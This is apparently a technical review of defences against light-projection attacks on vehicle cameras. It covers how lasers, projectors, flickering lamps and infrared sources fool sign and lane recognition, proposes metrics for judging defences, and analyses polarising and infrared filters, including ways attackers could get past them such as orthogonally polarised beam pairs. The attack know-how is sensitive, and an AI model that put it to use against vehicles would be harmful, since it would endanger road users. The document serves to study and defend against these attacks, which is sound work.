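# Defences against light-projection attacks on vehicle cameras: requirements and tests

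## How projected light changes what a vehicle camera records

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which warn a human driver or brake or steer on the driver's behalf, use cameras to read road signs, follow lane markings and spot pedestrians. In a light-projection attack, someone shines a laser, projector, lamp or infrared source at a sign, at the road or straight at the camera to make the vehicle's vision software report something that isn't there or misidentify something that is. The light the attacker adds is called injected light.

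The attacker needs no access to the car's computers and usually leaves nothing at the roadside once the lamp is off. A defence can therefore work only with the light itself or the image it left. It must remove the injected light or cancel its effect, leave ordinary vision intact, cope with faults, and finish in time for the car to react. The difficulty depends mostly on where along the camera's path the light entered.

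### From the road to an answer

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review of camera security by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), traces the path from scene to software through four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation, and the software that uses the data.

Light from the sun or from headlights bounces off a sign and enters the lens, which focuses it on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. These elements can't tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a filter that passes mostly red, green or blue light to each pixel. Every pixel collects light during the exposure time, and a readout circuit turns the total into a number. CMOS sensors, which are the cheaper type and common in cars, read their rows one after another. Because of this rolling shutter, the top and bottom of a picture are recorded at slightly different times. Many automotive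 sensors also produce high dynamic range (HDR) images, which hold detail in deep shadow and bright sun at once. Some use several light-sensitive elements per pixel, and others merge several exposures of the same scene.

An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours at each pixel, adjusts tone, reduces noise and often scales or compresses the picture. If the image is too bright, exposure control shortens the exposure or lowers the amplification for the next frames. A strong lamp can therefore change the whole picture, not only the spot where its light lands.

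The path ends at a neural network. A classifier names an object in an image, and a detector also locates it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a detector's output as a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

### What one pixel can and cannot keep

For a single pixel, most of this reduces to one line:

recorded value = clip(gain × (scene light + injected light))

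Gain combines exposure time and amplification. Clip replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum. A pixel at the maximum is saturated, and further light does not change its recorded value.

With a gain of 1 and the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that would have recorded 120 records 180 when projected light adds 60. Anyone who knows that the light added 60 can subtract it to recover 120. If the light adds 180, the sum is 300, but the sensor clips it to 255, and subtracting 180 gives 75 instead of 120. Every scene value from 75 upwards is then recorded as 255, so a grey patch at 120 and a white one at 230 look identical. A repair method has to guess the original value from neighbouring pixels or from what signs generally look like. The loss can be partial, though, because the three colours clip separately. A red laser may saturate the red value and leave some of the scene in green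 and blue.

The plus sign in the formula covers both light that reflects off a sign and light that goes straight into the lens, which need different corrections. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models a lamp that shines on a sign, using an equation in which the sign's surface multiplies the total of ambient light and lamp light. If the lamp is half as bright as the daylight, a pale part of the sign goes from 120 to 180, but a dark letter only goes from 12 to 18. Dividing by 1.5 corrects both values, while subtracting 60 everywhere would make the letter's value negative. Light that goes straight into the lens adds an amount that does not depend on the sign's surface, so subtraction is correct in that case. A defence that assumes the wrong case will leave some of the attack in the image even if it has measured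 the lamp perfectly.

Gain moves too. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, measured what exposure control did when they pointed a projector at a camera, and found that the whole sum shrinks by a dimming factor:

dimming factor = ambient light ÷ (ambient light + projector light)

Exposure control dims the image by a factor that depends on how much light reaches the camera from the projector and from the surroundings. If the two amounts are equal, the factor is one half. A pixel with 120 of scene light and 60 of injected light then records 90 instead of 180. A defence that subtracts the expected 60 gets 30 instead of the scene value of 120, so it has to undo the dimming first. Exposure control can also help recover clipped values. A sum of 300, which clips at full gain, records as 150 at half gain once the exposure loop has caught up. But the dimming also darkens parts of the picture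 that no injected light reached, so an attacker can hide things by adding light elsewhere.

The formula leaves out noise, tone adjustment and compression. Tone adjustment is nonlinear, so 60 units of light at the sensor do not become 60 units in the finished image. Correcting raw sensor values is therefore easier than correcting the image that reaches the neural network.

### Light on an object

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts attacks on vehicle cameras by whether the disturbance is in the scene, in light injected during capture, or on the front of the camera. It is more useful to divide injected-light attacks further by where the light enters, because each entry point leaves distinct traces that a defence might exploit.

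The simplest method is to shine light on the object. Duan, Mao and colleagues did this with a laser in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, a 2021 conference paper cited in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) used coloured beams on road signs, with a search procedure to choose their size, colour, strength and position. The best-known attack of this kind is the phantom. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 study of advanced driver-assistance systems, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues define a phantom as a depthless visual object that such a system treats as real. A projector or a screen can produce it. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 0.125 seconds, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Accounts of the timing differ. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising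 an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for a system made by Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driver assistance, both short enough that a driver could miss the image.

Nassi and colleagues used four cues to detect phantoms (projected objects): light, context, surface and depth. A projected pedestrian is flat, the texture of the asphalt shows through it, and its brightness may not match the surrounding light. Flatness is weaker evidence that a road sign is projected, because real signs are also flat. A projected sign can instead be identified because it lies in the same plane as the wall or road behind it.

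Lasers also leave physical traces. Their light occupies a very narrow band of wavelengths, makes a grainy pattern called speckle on rough surfaces, and is often polarised, meaning that its waves oscillate mainly in one direction. Daylight reflected from a matt surface is mostly unpolarised. A matt surface also scrambles the polarisation of a laser beam that hits it, so polarisation should be easier to detect on glossy surfaces and in light that enters the lens directly.

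### Light into the lens

In the crude form of the attack, a strong beam aimed at the camera saturates the sensor. Kühr and colleagues class the usual result as denial of service, because the camera stops being useful rather than producing false information. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a laser test of this kind on the depth camera of a small self-driving test car. Glare can also occur without an attacker, and *PaniCar* (2025) deals with the lights of emergency vehicles.

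Ghost images are a subtler effect. They form when a little of the light entering a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a pale polygon, as often happens in photographs taken towards the sun. In 2020, Man and colleagues found that a projector standing off to the side can put a pattern inside the polygon, so that the camera records, for example, a faint traffic sign on top of a real one. Outdoors, with the camera on a vehicle's bonnet and the projector about four metres away, they got the classifier to report the sign they wanted in 0% of attempts at noon, 51% at dusk and 42.9% at night. They attributed the noon failure to strong sunlight. These percentages are averages, and turning a stop sign into a yield sign worked every time at dusk and at night.

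Man and colleagues observed that the lamp, the centre of the image and the ghost lie on one line, and that the distances between them are in a fixed ratio for each ghost. A defender who finds the lamp can therefore work out where to check for a ghost. But the lamp can be outside the picture, and harmless ghosts from the sun follow the same rule, so position alone does not show an attack. The pattern inside the ghost is a better clue. It is coarse, and it gets coarser with distance. At five metres, the researchers had only a two-by-two grid of blocks to work with.

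### Light that changes during capture

A lamp that flickers too fast for a driver to notice fills a rolling-shutter camera's picture with coloured stripes, because each row records a different part of the flicker. The camera that Guo and colleagues attacked, a model in the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system, takes 30 microseconds to read each of its 1,088 rows, so the last row begins about 33 milliseconds after the first.

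In a 2024 study, researchers projected light onto a stop sign and drove past it at around 10 km/h in daytime. On average, their classifier misread 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew its internal workings, and 73.4% when they could only feed it images and see its outputs. The light barely affected the detector, whose boxes overlapped the sign's true position at about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. A defence that checks only whether the sign is still where it should be would have missed the attack.

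A flickering lamp leaves stripes that run along the sensor's rows, whatever the shape or tilt of the sign. Stripes from paint or shadow would line up with the rows only by chance. The exposure time limits how sharp the lamp's stripes can be. With an exposure of one millisecond, any change in the lamp's light is smeared over roughly 33 rows, and a longer exposure smears it further. HDR cameras that merge several exposures have another weakness, because a pulse can brighten one exposure and miss the next. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) showed this on several commercial cameras.

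### Light outside human vision

Silicon sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. A camera's colour filters were not designed to separate this light by colour, so it tends to give a sign a red, purple or magenta cast in the image, even though the sign looks unaltered to a passer-by. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses infrared light-emitting diodes that an attacker can switch and rearrange from a distance.

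In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), the infrared attack succeeded less often when the camera was farther from the sign and at a steeper angle to it, because less of the reflection was visible. According to the same study, the attack should carry over to other cameras because CMOS sensors have very similar sensitivity between 800 and 1,000 nanometres. If so, defenders can also look for or block the same band on any of these cameras. An infrared filter in front of the sensor can block the light by its wavelength before the image is recorded. The infrared is harder to detect in the finished image, because by then it has merged into the ordinary colour values.

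### Commercial cars, test cars and simulations

Evidence from commercial driving systems in motion is old and limited. Besides the Tesla study, *MobilBye* (2019) used a portable projector on a drone to show false traffic signs to a Mobileye system, with a moving car as the intended target. The results of these two studies may not hold for systems now on sale. Domeke and colleagues tested a comma 3X, an aftermarket driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software, but the car was parked.

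The researchers behind the flicker attack used a real car and a realistic camera, with their own recognition software processing the images. In the near-infrared study, researchers also drove a car past a sign, at 10 and 30 km/h. In their work on ghosts, Man and colleagues left the attacker to solve the problem of tracking a moving camera. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small robot cars moving at one to two metres per second, and saw large steering deviations. Khan and colleagues only simulated their attack, which combined an infrared attack on the camera with false signals to the LiDAR, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They also name limited real-world testing as a gap in the studies they reviewed.

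According to *SoK* (2025), a further review, on how sensor attacks disrupt vehicles, a misread frame leads to a driving error only if the misreading persists and happens in a situation where it matters. For example, a laser distorts the image, the software misses a traffic light, planning goes wrong, and the car breaks a rule. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made a recognition model miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on the complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. Because persistence matters, Guo and colleagues measured how consistent the wrong answers were. A simpler version of their flicker attack, without the timing control, caused misreadings in 54.5% of frames on average, but the wrong answers kept changing within each 1.5-second window. An anomaly detector could notice those changes and hand control back to the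 driver.

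## The four requirements on a defence

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Shield*, proposed putting a rotating polarising filter in front of the camera to block lasers. Before describing the device, they listed four things that a defence against lasers has to do:

- Eliminate or weaken the laser in the captured image, so that the vision software answers as if there were no laser.
- Leave the answer alone when the laser does no harm, or when there is no laser.
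- Tolerate faults, because driving scenes are complex and keep changing.
- Add almost no computation, because the car has to react quickly.

None of the requirements is specific to lasers, so they also apply to projectors and infrared lamps. The first requirement has two parts, reducing the light and getting a correct answer, and a defence can meet one without the other. In the researchers' simulation on 500 images, filtering out 20% of the laser light corrected 27.3% of the wrong answers, while filtering out 80% still left 12.7% of them wrong. The researchers measured correct answers because those are what the car needs.

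### What a 2020 survey asked for

Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, drew on 184 papers about connected and autonomous vehicles and suggested criteria for defending most parts of the car. They gave only two criteria for defending the camera against a strong beam that blinds it. The defence should not need expensive changes to the vehicle, and it should work against as many wavelengths as possible.

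These criteria barely overlap with the four requirements. Zhang and colleagues use "cost" to mean computing time, while Pham and Xiong use it to mean the price of modifying the car. A filter on a motor needs very little computing but adds a moving part to every camera, so it could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The wavelength criterion has no counterpart among the four requirements, even though Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can use any colour. Neither of the camera criteria covers whether the car can still detect its surroundings.

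Pham and Xiong's criteria for defences against other attacks partly overlap with these requirements. For altered images that fool a neural network, they add efficient computation. For false LiDAR signals, they want a quick response, and they say that detecting the attack may be enough, though separating real signals from false ones would be better. Their radar criteria are closest to the four requirements, because a defence must keep working over time and in many circumstances, and must not interfere with the vehicle's other services. Critics said that a radar defence from 2015 did interfere with them. It switched off the radar's own signal at random moments, so that any strong signal still coming in had to be fake, but collision warning and adaptive cruise control depend on the same radar.

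According to the survey, a removable near-infrared filter could meet both camera criteria. That seems doubtful, because the survey also describes an experiment in which a red laser permanently blinded a camera, and a near-infrared filter lets red light through. Neither list requires a defence to protect the sensor from permanent damage, and software that repairs images can't help once the sensor is destroyed.

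### Three rates and their denominators

Zhang and colleagues turned the first three requirements into rates. Write U for the undefended model, meaning the vision software on its own, and D for the defended model, the same software with the defence in place. If # stands for the number of scenes in which a condition holds, the rates are:

defence success rate = #(U wrong and D right) ÷ #(U wrong)

preservation rate = #(U right and D right) ÷ #(U right)

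fault tolerance rate = #(U wrong and D right, added up over all settings) ÷ (number of settings × #(U wrong))

The denominator of the success rate is the number of scenes in which the attack works. If failed attacks counted too, a weak laser would make any defence look good. Some scenes may still be counted wrongly, because the model would misread the sign even without a laser. Zhang and colleagues photographed each sign without a laser to rule this out.

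The denominator of the preservation rate is the number of scenes that the undefended model reads correctly. Images that it misreads don't count, even if the defence corrects them. The requirement covers clean images, which contain no injected light, and control images, which contain injected light that fails to fool the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues calculated the rate on control images only, but the same formula works on clean images, and a study should report the two results separately. Their abbreviation for the rate, FPR (functionality-preserving rate), is confusing because FPR usually means false-positive rate, which should be low in a good defence, while the preservation rate should be high.

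The fault tolerance rate is the share of scene-and-setting pairs for which the model answers correctly. For the polarising filter, a setting is an angle, and the researchers used ten of them, from 0 to 90 degrees. If 60 scenes fool the undefended model, there are 600 pairs, and 360 correct answers give a rate of 60%. This is the average success rate across the ten angles, so a filter fixed at a randomly chosen one would do equally well on average. The average does not show how the failures are spread across scenes. A rate of 60% could mean that the model gets every scene right at six angles, or that it gets 36 scenes right at every angle and 24 at none, in which case turning the filter would not help.

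All three rates depend on what counts as a right answer. Zhang and colleagues accepted "street sign" for every traffic sign, so their scores don't measure whether a car could distinguish a U-turn sign from a no-passing sign.

### A worked example with 100 scenes

Suppose researchers test a defence on 100 scenes with injected light. The light causes the undefended model to misclassify 60 of them, and the defended model classifies 54 of those correctly. The undefended model classifies the other 40 correctly, and the defended model still gets 38 of them right.

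| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model wrong | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Undefended model right | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The defence success rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and the preservation rate is 38 out of 40, or 95%. Two images are newly wrong. Accuracy on lit scenes rises from 40% to 92%, which is the average of the two rates weighted by the size of each group:

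0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 95% = 92%

The weights depend on the attack. If a weaker lamp fooled the undefended model in only 10 of the 100 scenes and both rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 90% to 94.5%. The gain would shrink from 52 points to 4.5, with no change in the defence. Accuracy gains are therefore hard to compare between studies. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to repair lit images of signs and reports an average accuracy improvement of 54.8%. Nobody can convert that figure into a defence success rate without the starting accuracy.

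A 90% success rate might be the best possible here. If the model would have misread six of the 60 signs without injected light, a defence that perfectly restored the clean images would let it read no more than 54 correctly.

The table does not cover clean images, although almost all driving happens without an attack. Standard defences can make a network perform much worse on these images. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested nine such defences on a German collection of traffic-sign images. One of their networks scored 96.0% on clean images and 75.8% on images with simulated light interference. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered those scores by 4.8 and 7.5 points. Randomly resizing and padding the images lowered them by 22.0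 and 8.3 points.

A drop in accuracy sets only an upper limit on the preservation rate. The median filter lowers clean accuracy from 96.0% to 91.2%, so the preservation rate is at most 91.2 ÷ 96.0, or 95.0%. It is lower if the filter also corrected some images that were misclassified without it.

### Defences that pass one test and fail another

A useless defence can score perfectly on some measures. Doing nothing preserves every clean scene, takes no computing time and has no parts to break, but it rescues no attacked scenes. Closing a shutter over the lens blocks all the injected light, so it would score perfectly on residual light, the share that remains after the defence has acted. But the shutter also blocks the view of the road, and it would do badly on the success and preservation rates because the model can't recognise signs in a black image.

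Even a perfectly restored image is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the junction. Zhang and colleagues timed one image-restoration model at 3.5 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 49 metres in that time. A defence that works perfectly at one of ten tested settings and fails at the rest could score 100% for success but only 10% for fault tolerance, and a knock to the camera mount might be enough to disable it.

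A perfect score on every requirement proves little if the test images are too alike. A program that ignores the camera and always answers "stop sign" gets full marks on a test made up only of stop signs, and it needs almost no computing. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has this weakness because "street sign" is the right answer for every image. Their filter doesn't benefit from it, since it leaves the classifier unchanged, but a reader couldn't tell that from the scores alone. A better test set would have different right answers for different images and include some images with no sign.

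### Four kinds of defence and their measures

The success and preservation rates compare the defended model's answers with the undefended model's. Some defences don't produce an answer, and others have no settings to vary.

Removal acts on the injected light or its trace in the image, using methods such as camera filters and software that repairs the picture. Cao and colleagues also mention physical barriers around signs that make it harder to shine light on them. The vision software is unchanged and still gives an answer, so all four requirements apply, and so does residual light. A fixed barrier has no angle to adjust, so a fault test has to vary something else, such as the barrier's position or the dirt on it.

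Detection raises an alarm but doesn't change the image. It can be measured by the share of attacks detected, the share of clean images that cause false alarms, and the delay. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) reports a detection rate of 96% for attacks that use reflected infrared laser light. Chi and Msahli's *Laser Guard* reports filtering out about 70–75% of attacked images of street signs. Neither figure is a defence success rate, because an alarm doesn't identify the sign. In the patent text *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the detector only sends an indicator to a decision module, which decides what the vehicle should do.

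A detector's defence success rate can't be calculated until someone specifies how the car responds to an alarm. Suppose a detector raises the alarm in 57 of the 60 scenes that fool the model. If the car then ignores the sign, it still reads none of the 60 signs correctly, and the success rate is 0%. If it looks the sign up on a map and finds the right one in 50 scenes, the success rate is 50/60, or 83%. If it brakes at every alarm, anyone with a laser can make the car stop.

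The response to an alarm also affects control images. An alarm on a control image is correct because the light is there, but the model had classified the sign correctly. If the detector flags 30 of the 40 control images and the car ignores those signs, the preservation rate is at most 25%, even with no false alarms.

Training the model on attacked images doesn't remove the projected light, so residual light is irrelevant. The success and preservation rates do apply, with the model before retraining as the undefended one. The training happens in advance and usually adds nothing to the processing time per image. This defence has no setting to vary, but researchers can vary the colour and position of the light, which tests something close to Pham and Xiong's wavelength criterion. Cao and colleagues criticise retraining for assuming that the defender knows the attack patterns, which attackers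 can keep changing. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call training on attacked images the most widely adopted defence and say that it lowers accuracy on clean images. They didn't test this, because they compared only methods that train on clean images.

Some defences issue a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within an assumed limit can change the model's output. *Invisible Reflections* found that a recent defence of this kind wrongly certified at least 33.5% of cases under infrared laser light. Tests of these defences therefore need to measure how often the certificates are wrong.

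Some defences compare the camera's reading with separate evidence from other sensors or a map. If the defence produces a corrected reading, the success and preservation rates apply to that final reading, and the delay includes the wait for the slowest source. If it only reports a conflict, it should be measured as a detector. A fault test should also cover a dead sensor or an outdated map.

Combining sensors helps only if the car handles disagreements between them well. According to the trade publication Power Systems Design, Nassi and colleagues suspect that cars treat flat projections as real objects because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, even though their depth sensors could tell the difference. Khan and colleagues complain in *SoK* that papers often recommend combining sensors without testing whether the combination withstands the attack. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a related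 system, PhySense, which checks whether the objects in a scene fit together in space and time. They timed its workloads and ran parts of it in parallel to fit the car's control cycle, then tried it in simulations and on real drives. They designed it for physical attacks in general, not specifically for injected light.

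## Removing light before or during capture

Once injected light has saturated a pixel, software can only estimate what the pixel would otherwise have recorded. A defence that acts earlier can avoid this loss, either by blocking the light in front of the sensor or by discarding a spoiled exposure before the camera merges it with good ones. Such a defence needs a property that distinguishes injected light from ordinary light. Researchers have tried polarisation, wavelength and timing, but an attacker with a different light source can get around each of them.

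### Laser Shield's rotating polariser

Zhang and colleagues chose polarisation for their device, Laser Shield, because the waves of many laser beams oscillate along one line, while those of daylight oscillate in all directions. A polariser is a filter that passes only the part of the light that oscillates along its transmission axis. If θ is the angle between that axis and the beam's oscillation, Malus's law gives the intensity that gets through:

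I_out = I_in cos²θ

An ideal polariser transmits a fraction cos²θ of a linearly polarised beam, where θ is the angle between the beam's polarisation and the filter's axis. The whole beam passes at 0 degrees, half of it at 45 degrees and none at 90 degrees. Unpolarised light contains all angles equally, and cos²θ averages one half over them, so the filter halves unpolarised daylight at any setting.

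Nobody can tell in advance how the attacker's beam will be polarised, so a motor turns the polariser in small steps. At each step, the software squares every red, green and blue value in the picture and adds up the squares. Zhang and colleagues call this total the RGB energy. After the sweep, the motor returns the polariser to the angle with the lowest total. The reasoning is that ordinary light contributes about the same amount at every angle, so the total should be lowest where the least laser light gets through. A passing headlight could upset this by changing the total between steps.

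The usual measure of image energy converts the picture to grey before squaring:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

These weights imitate human vision, which is much less sensitive to blue. A green laser that adds 200 to a pixel's green value raises its grey value by 117.4, but a blue laser that adds 200 to the blue value raises it by only 22.8. After squaring, the green laser counts about 26 times as much as the blue one, and other changes in the picture can easily hide the blue beam. With RGB energy, both lasers add 40,000 to a dark pixel. Zhang and colleagues compared each measure with the curve that Malus's law predicts. In one scene, the mean squared error was 0.007 for grey-scale energy and 0.004 for RGB energy. In another, the errors were 0.291 and 0.002.

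The search can miss the darkest angle, which is the only one the defence needs, because it covers just 90 degrees. Zhang and colleagues state that this is enough to include the full range of laser intensities, but that is true only if the sweep starts parallel or perpendicular to the beam's polarisation direction. The sweep includes the darkest angle from only half of the possible starting positions. For example, if it runs from 45 degrees before the polarisation direction to 45 degrees after it, the transmitted share rises from one half to one and falls back to one half, so even the best angle lets half the beam through. A sweep of 180 degrees always includes the darkest angle, but it needs about twice as many pictures.

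Suppose daylight from a sign has a brightness of 1, and a laser beam in the same part of the picture has a brightness of 4. Zhang and colleagues' polariser has an extinction ratio of 100:1, meaning it passes 100 times as much light along its axis as across it. In the ideal case, it passes everything along the axis. At the best angle, the beam then drops from 4 to 0.04 and the sign from 1 to 0.5, so the beam is only 0.08 times as bright as the sign. At the worst angle, the beam stays at 4 while the sign drops to 0.5, so the beam becomes eight times as bright as the sign. A polariser more than about 45 degrees from its best angle makes the attack stronger.

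### Results in simulation, in the lab and on the road

Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of a polariser on 500 images, without using a real one. They drew a coloured tube of light across each image and weakened it in steps. Removing 40% of the added light corrected 53.5% of the wrong answers, and removing 60% corrected 76.9%. Removing all of it corrected 100%, because that restores the original image. The simulation left the rest of the picture at full brightness, whereas a real polariser would dim that too.

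They then built a dataset called LAPA in a dark optical laboratory. It combines three signs (a blue U-turn sign, a red no-passing sign and a yellow crosswalk sign) with three laser colours and three beam directions, giving 27 laser-lit scenes. They photographed each scene once without the polariser and ten times with it, at ten different angles. Three photographs of the signs without a laser bring the total to 300. The vision software was ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

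The study compared Laser Shield with three ways of processing the image after capture. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. The third method cleans up the image with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that generates images and can paint over damaged parts of a picture.

| Defence | Defence success rate | Preservation rate |
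|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 33.3% | 88.9% |
| Pixel deflection | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Diffusion model | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Laser Shield | 100% | 100% |

The first two are weak baselines because they were designed to counter faint changes spread over a whole image, whereas a laser beam is bright and concentrated. A fixed polariser is a more useful comparison. Its success rate on LAPA, averaged over the ten angles, was 60%, so choosing the angle improved the rate by 40 percentage points.

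These percentages come from a small number of scenes. All the success rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the laser fooled the classifier in either 9 or 18 of the 27 scenes. If so, the diffusion model failed on only one or two scenes that Laser Shield got right. The classifier's task was only to label each picture "street sign", whichever sign it showed. The search was also easy, since it chose among only ten photographs of a static scene.

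Zhang and colleagues tested Laser Shield outside the lab on three scenes they chose themselves. Under laser light, the classifier labelled a stop sign an "analog clock", a bicycle-lane sign a "balloon" and a white car a "spotlight". With Laser Shield, it labelled both signs "street sign" and the car "minivan". The polariser therefore works on at least some real road scenes, but three examples are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers left installing the polariser and its motor on a self-driving system for future work.

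The motor could be a problem. *PARAPH*, a study of how to tell real faces from fakes by their polarisation, describes earlier cameras that turned a polariser between frames. According to *PARAPH* (2016), turning one fast enough for video is complex and therefore not cheap. A newer type of sensor does without moving parts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Polarization-based Vision using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection*, describe chips that record light through tiny polarisers at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees in a single shot. From those four readings, software can calculate what any pixel would record at its own best angle:

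darkest value = ½ × (s₀ − √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here s₀ is half the sum of the four readings, s₁ is the 0-degree reading minus the 90-degree one, and s₂ is the 45-degree reading minus the 135-degree one. In the ideal case above, with the beam at 0 degrees and perfect polarisers, the readings at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 4.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Then s₀ = 5, s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 0, so the darkest value is 0.5, which is what the sign contributes. The calculation gives the wrong result if the beam saturates any of the four readings, although in this example the 90-degree reading alone would still be correct.

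### When injected light is not polarised in one direction

Both the motor and the chip work only if the injected light is polarised when it reaches the camera. The beams from Zhang and colleagues' three laser pointers evidently were polarised, because they faded out as the polariser turned. Light from other sources may not be polarised.

A polarising filter should easily block light from an ordinary LCD projector. The projector controls brightness with liquid crystals between two polarisers, so, according to Li and colleagues, its light always oscillates along one line. But this line may differ between colours. The trade site Projector Reviews mentions reports that some Sony projectors polarise green light at right angles to red and blue. A filter angled to block red and blue from such a projector would let green through.

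DLP projectors control brightness with tiny mirrors, which don't need polarised light, so a polariser in front of the camera would probably dim the projected image about as much as the rest of the scene. The same goes for LEDs, whose light Zhang and colleagues class as unpolarised. If the polariser halves both the injected light and the daylight, a beam that was four times as bright as the sign is still four times as bright.

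A polariser can even create a new weakness. Li and colleagues modified an LCD projector so that its light had the same brightness everywhere but a different polarisation direction at each point. People and ordinary cameras see plain white light, but a picture appears behind a polariser, because it dims light by an amount that depends on the polarisation direction (Malus's law). The attack fooled software that finds glass and estimates shapes from polarisation. The team did not test it on cars, and it would work only on surfaces that preserve polarisation.

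How well road surfaces and signs preserve polarisation also matters for Laser Shield. For Canada's defence research agency, Lavigne and Breton (2009) shone a polarised green laser at dozens of materials and measured how much polarisation the reflected light had lost (*Influence of solid target reflectivity and incident angle on depolarization ratio*). The linear depolarisation ratio is usually defined as the reflected light polarised at right angles to the original polarisation, divided by the reflected light polarised parallel to it. A ratio of 0 means the surface preserved the polarisation completely, and a ratio of 1 means none is left.

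| Surface | Linear depolarisation ratio, 0 to 45 degrees |
|---|---|
| Bare aluminium | 0.01–0.10 |
| Green-coloured steel | 0.06–0.37 |
| Asphalt | 0.30–0.37 |
| Concrete | 0.35–0.41 |

Of these materials, the coloured steel is the closest to a painted sign. When the laser hit it head-on, the ratio was about 0.06, and the polariser from the ideal case would have reduced the beam from 4 times the sign's brightness to about 0.5 times. At 45 degrees, the ratio reached 0.37, so more than a quarter of the reflected laser light would pass even at the polariser's best angle. The beam would still be 2.2 times as bright as the sign, compared with 0.08 times in the ideal case. Asphalt's ratio is about as high even when the laser hits it head-on, so a polariser would do little against false lane lines drawn on the road with a laser.

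The camera's position also affects how depolarised the reflected light is. For most of the seven samples measured in *Depolarization of diffusely reflecting man-made objects*, depolarisation was lowest in the mirror direction, the direction in which a mirror would reflect the light, and rose as the angles increased. A car's camera will rarely be in the mirror direction of an attacker's lamp.

Real traffic signs are more complicated than painted steel because their sheeting is retroreflective. According to the FHWA, the US highway agency, this means that it sends headlight beams back towards the vehicle. The sheeting would therefore return much of a roadside laser's light to the laser, and the camera would receive light scattered in other directions. In *Polarized laser retroreflectance*, Egan (1997) bounced a polarised red laser off 18 substances and found significant depolarisation. Whether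 sign sheeting does the same depends on its design, so it would have to be measured separately.

These measurements seem to conflict with the perfect score on LAPA. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a beam in front of the sign, so some of the light their camera recorded may have been scattered by dust and air, which can preserve polarisation better than paint does. That could explain the conflict, but it would also mean that their result does not apply to a laser spot on the sign itself.

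Even perfectly polarised light can defeat the filter if it comes from two beams. Suppose two beams of equal intensity I overlap, one polarised at right angles to the other. When the polariser makes an angle θ with the first beam, it makes an angle of 90° − θ with the second, and the total that gets through is:

I cos²θ + I cos²(90° − θ) = I cos²θ + I sin²θ = I

When the two beams overlap, turning the polariser changes nothing. It passes half of their combined 2I at every angle, just as it passes half of the daylight, so the search has no minimum to find. If the beams land on different parts of the picture, the sum of squares has a minimum at 45 degrees, but at that angle the polariser halves the light from the sign as well as each beam, so nothing improves. The four-direction chip works out the best angle for each pixel, so it could handle beams that land apart, but it can't separate overlapping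 ones.

### Filters that block infrared

An infrared-cut filter blocks light by wavelength, so it works whether or not the light is polarised. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* tests one directly. The attack uses a persistence-of-vision display, a spinning arm of infrared LEDs whose light blurs into a steady shape. The researchers put it in front of a traffic sign and photographed it with the same Sony image sensor, once with the filter and once without.

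Two sign classifiers misread every image taken without the filter but correctly read every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. The result was the same when the display showed a full circle instead of two segments. Because the sensor was identical, a difference between cameras can't explain the improvement. The classifiers needed no retraining, and the filter should also help against other infrared attacks.

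Some cars already have cameras with filters that block infrared light. In a 2014 experiment that Pham and Xiong describe, visible LEDs and lasers blinded a Mobileye camera, but an infrared LED did not, because the camera's narrow-band filters blocked it. The persistence-of-vision attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter. Manufacturers may leave the filter out to improve vision in the dark, and adding one to cars already on the road may be impractical.

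The filter does not block visible light. The same study also tested a display with coloured LEDs, placed in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused a misreading in every image at all four distances, from 5 to 20 metres. Red, green and yellow circles caused far fewer misreadings, and none at 5 metres. The filter still helps because it forces the attacker to use light that is easier for people to notice.

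### Throwing out a bad exposure

HDR imaging can protect a camera against steady glare because it combines long and short exposures. Where the long exposure saturates, the short one may still contain detail. In *SoK*, Kühr and colleagues used their test rig to show that HDR imaging can mitigate blinding attacks.

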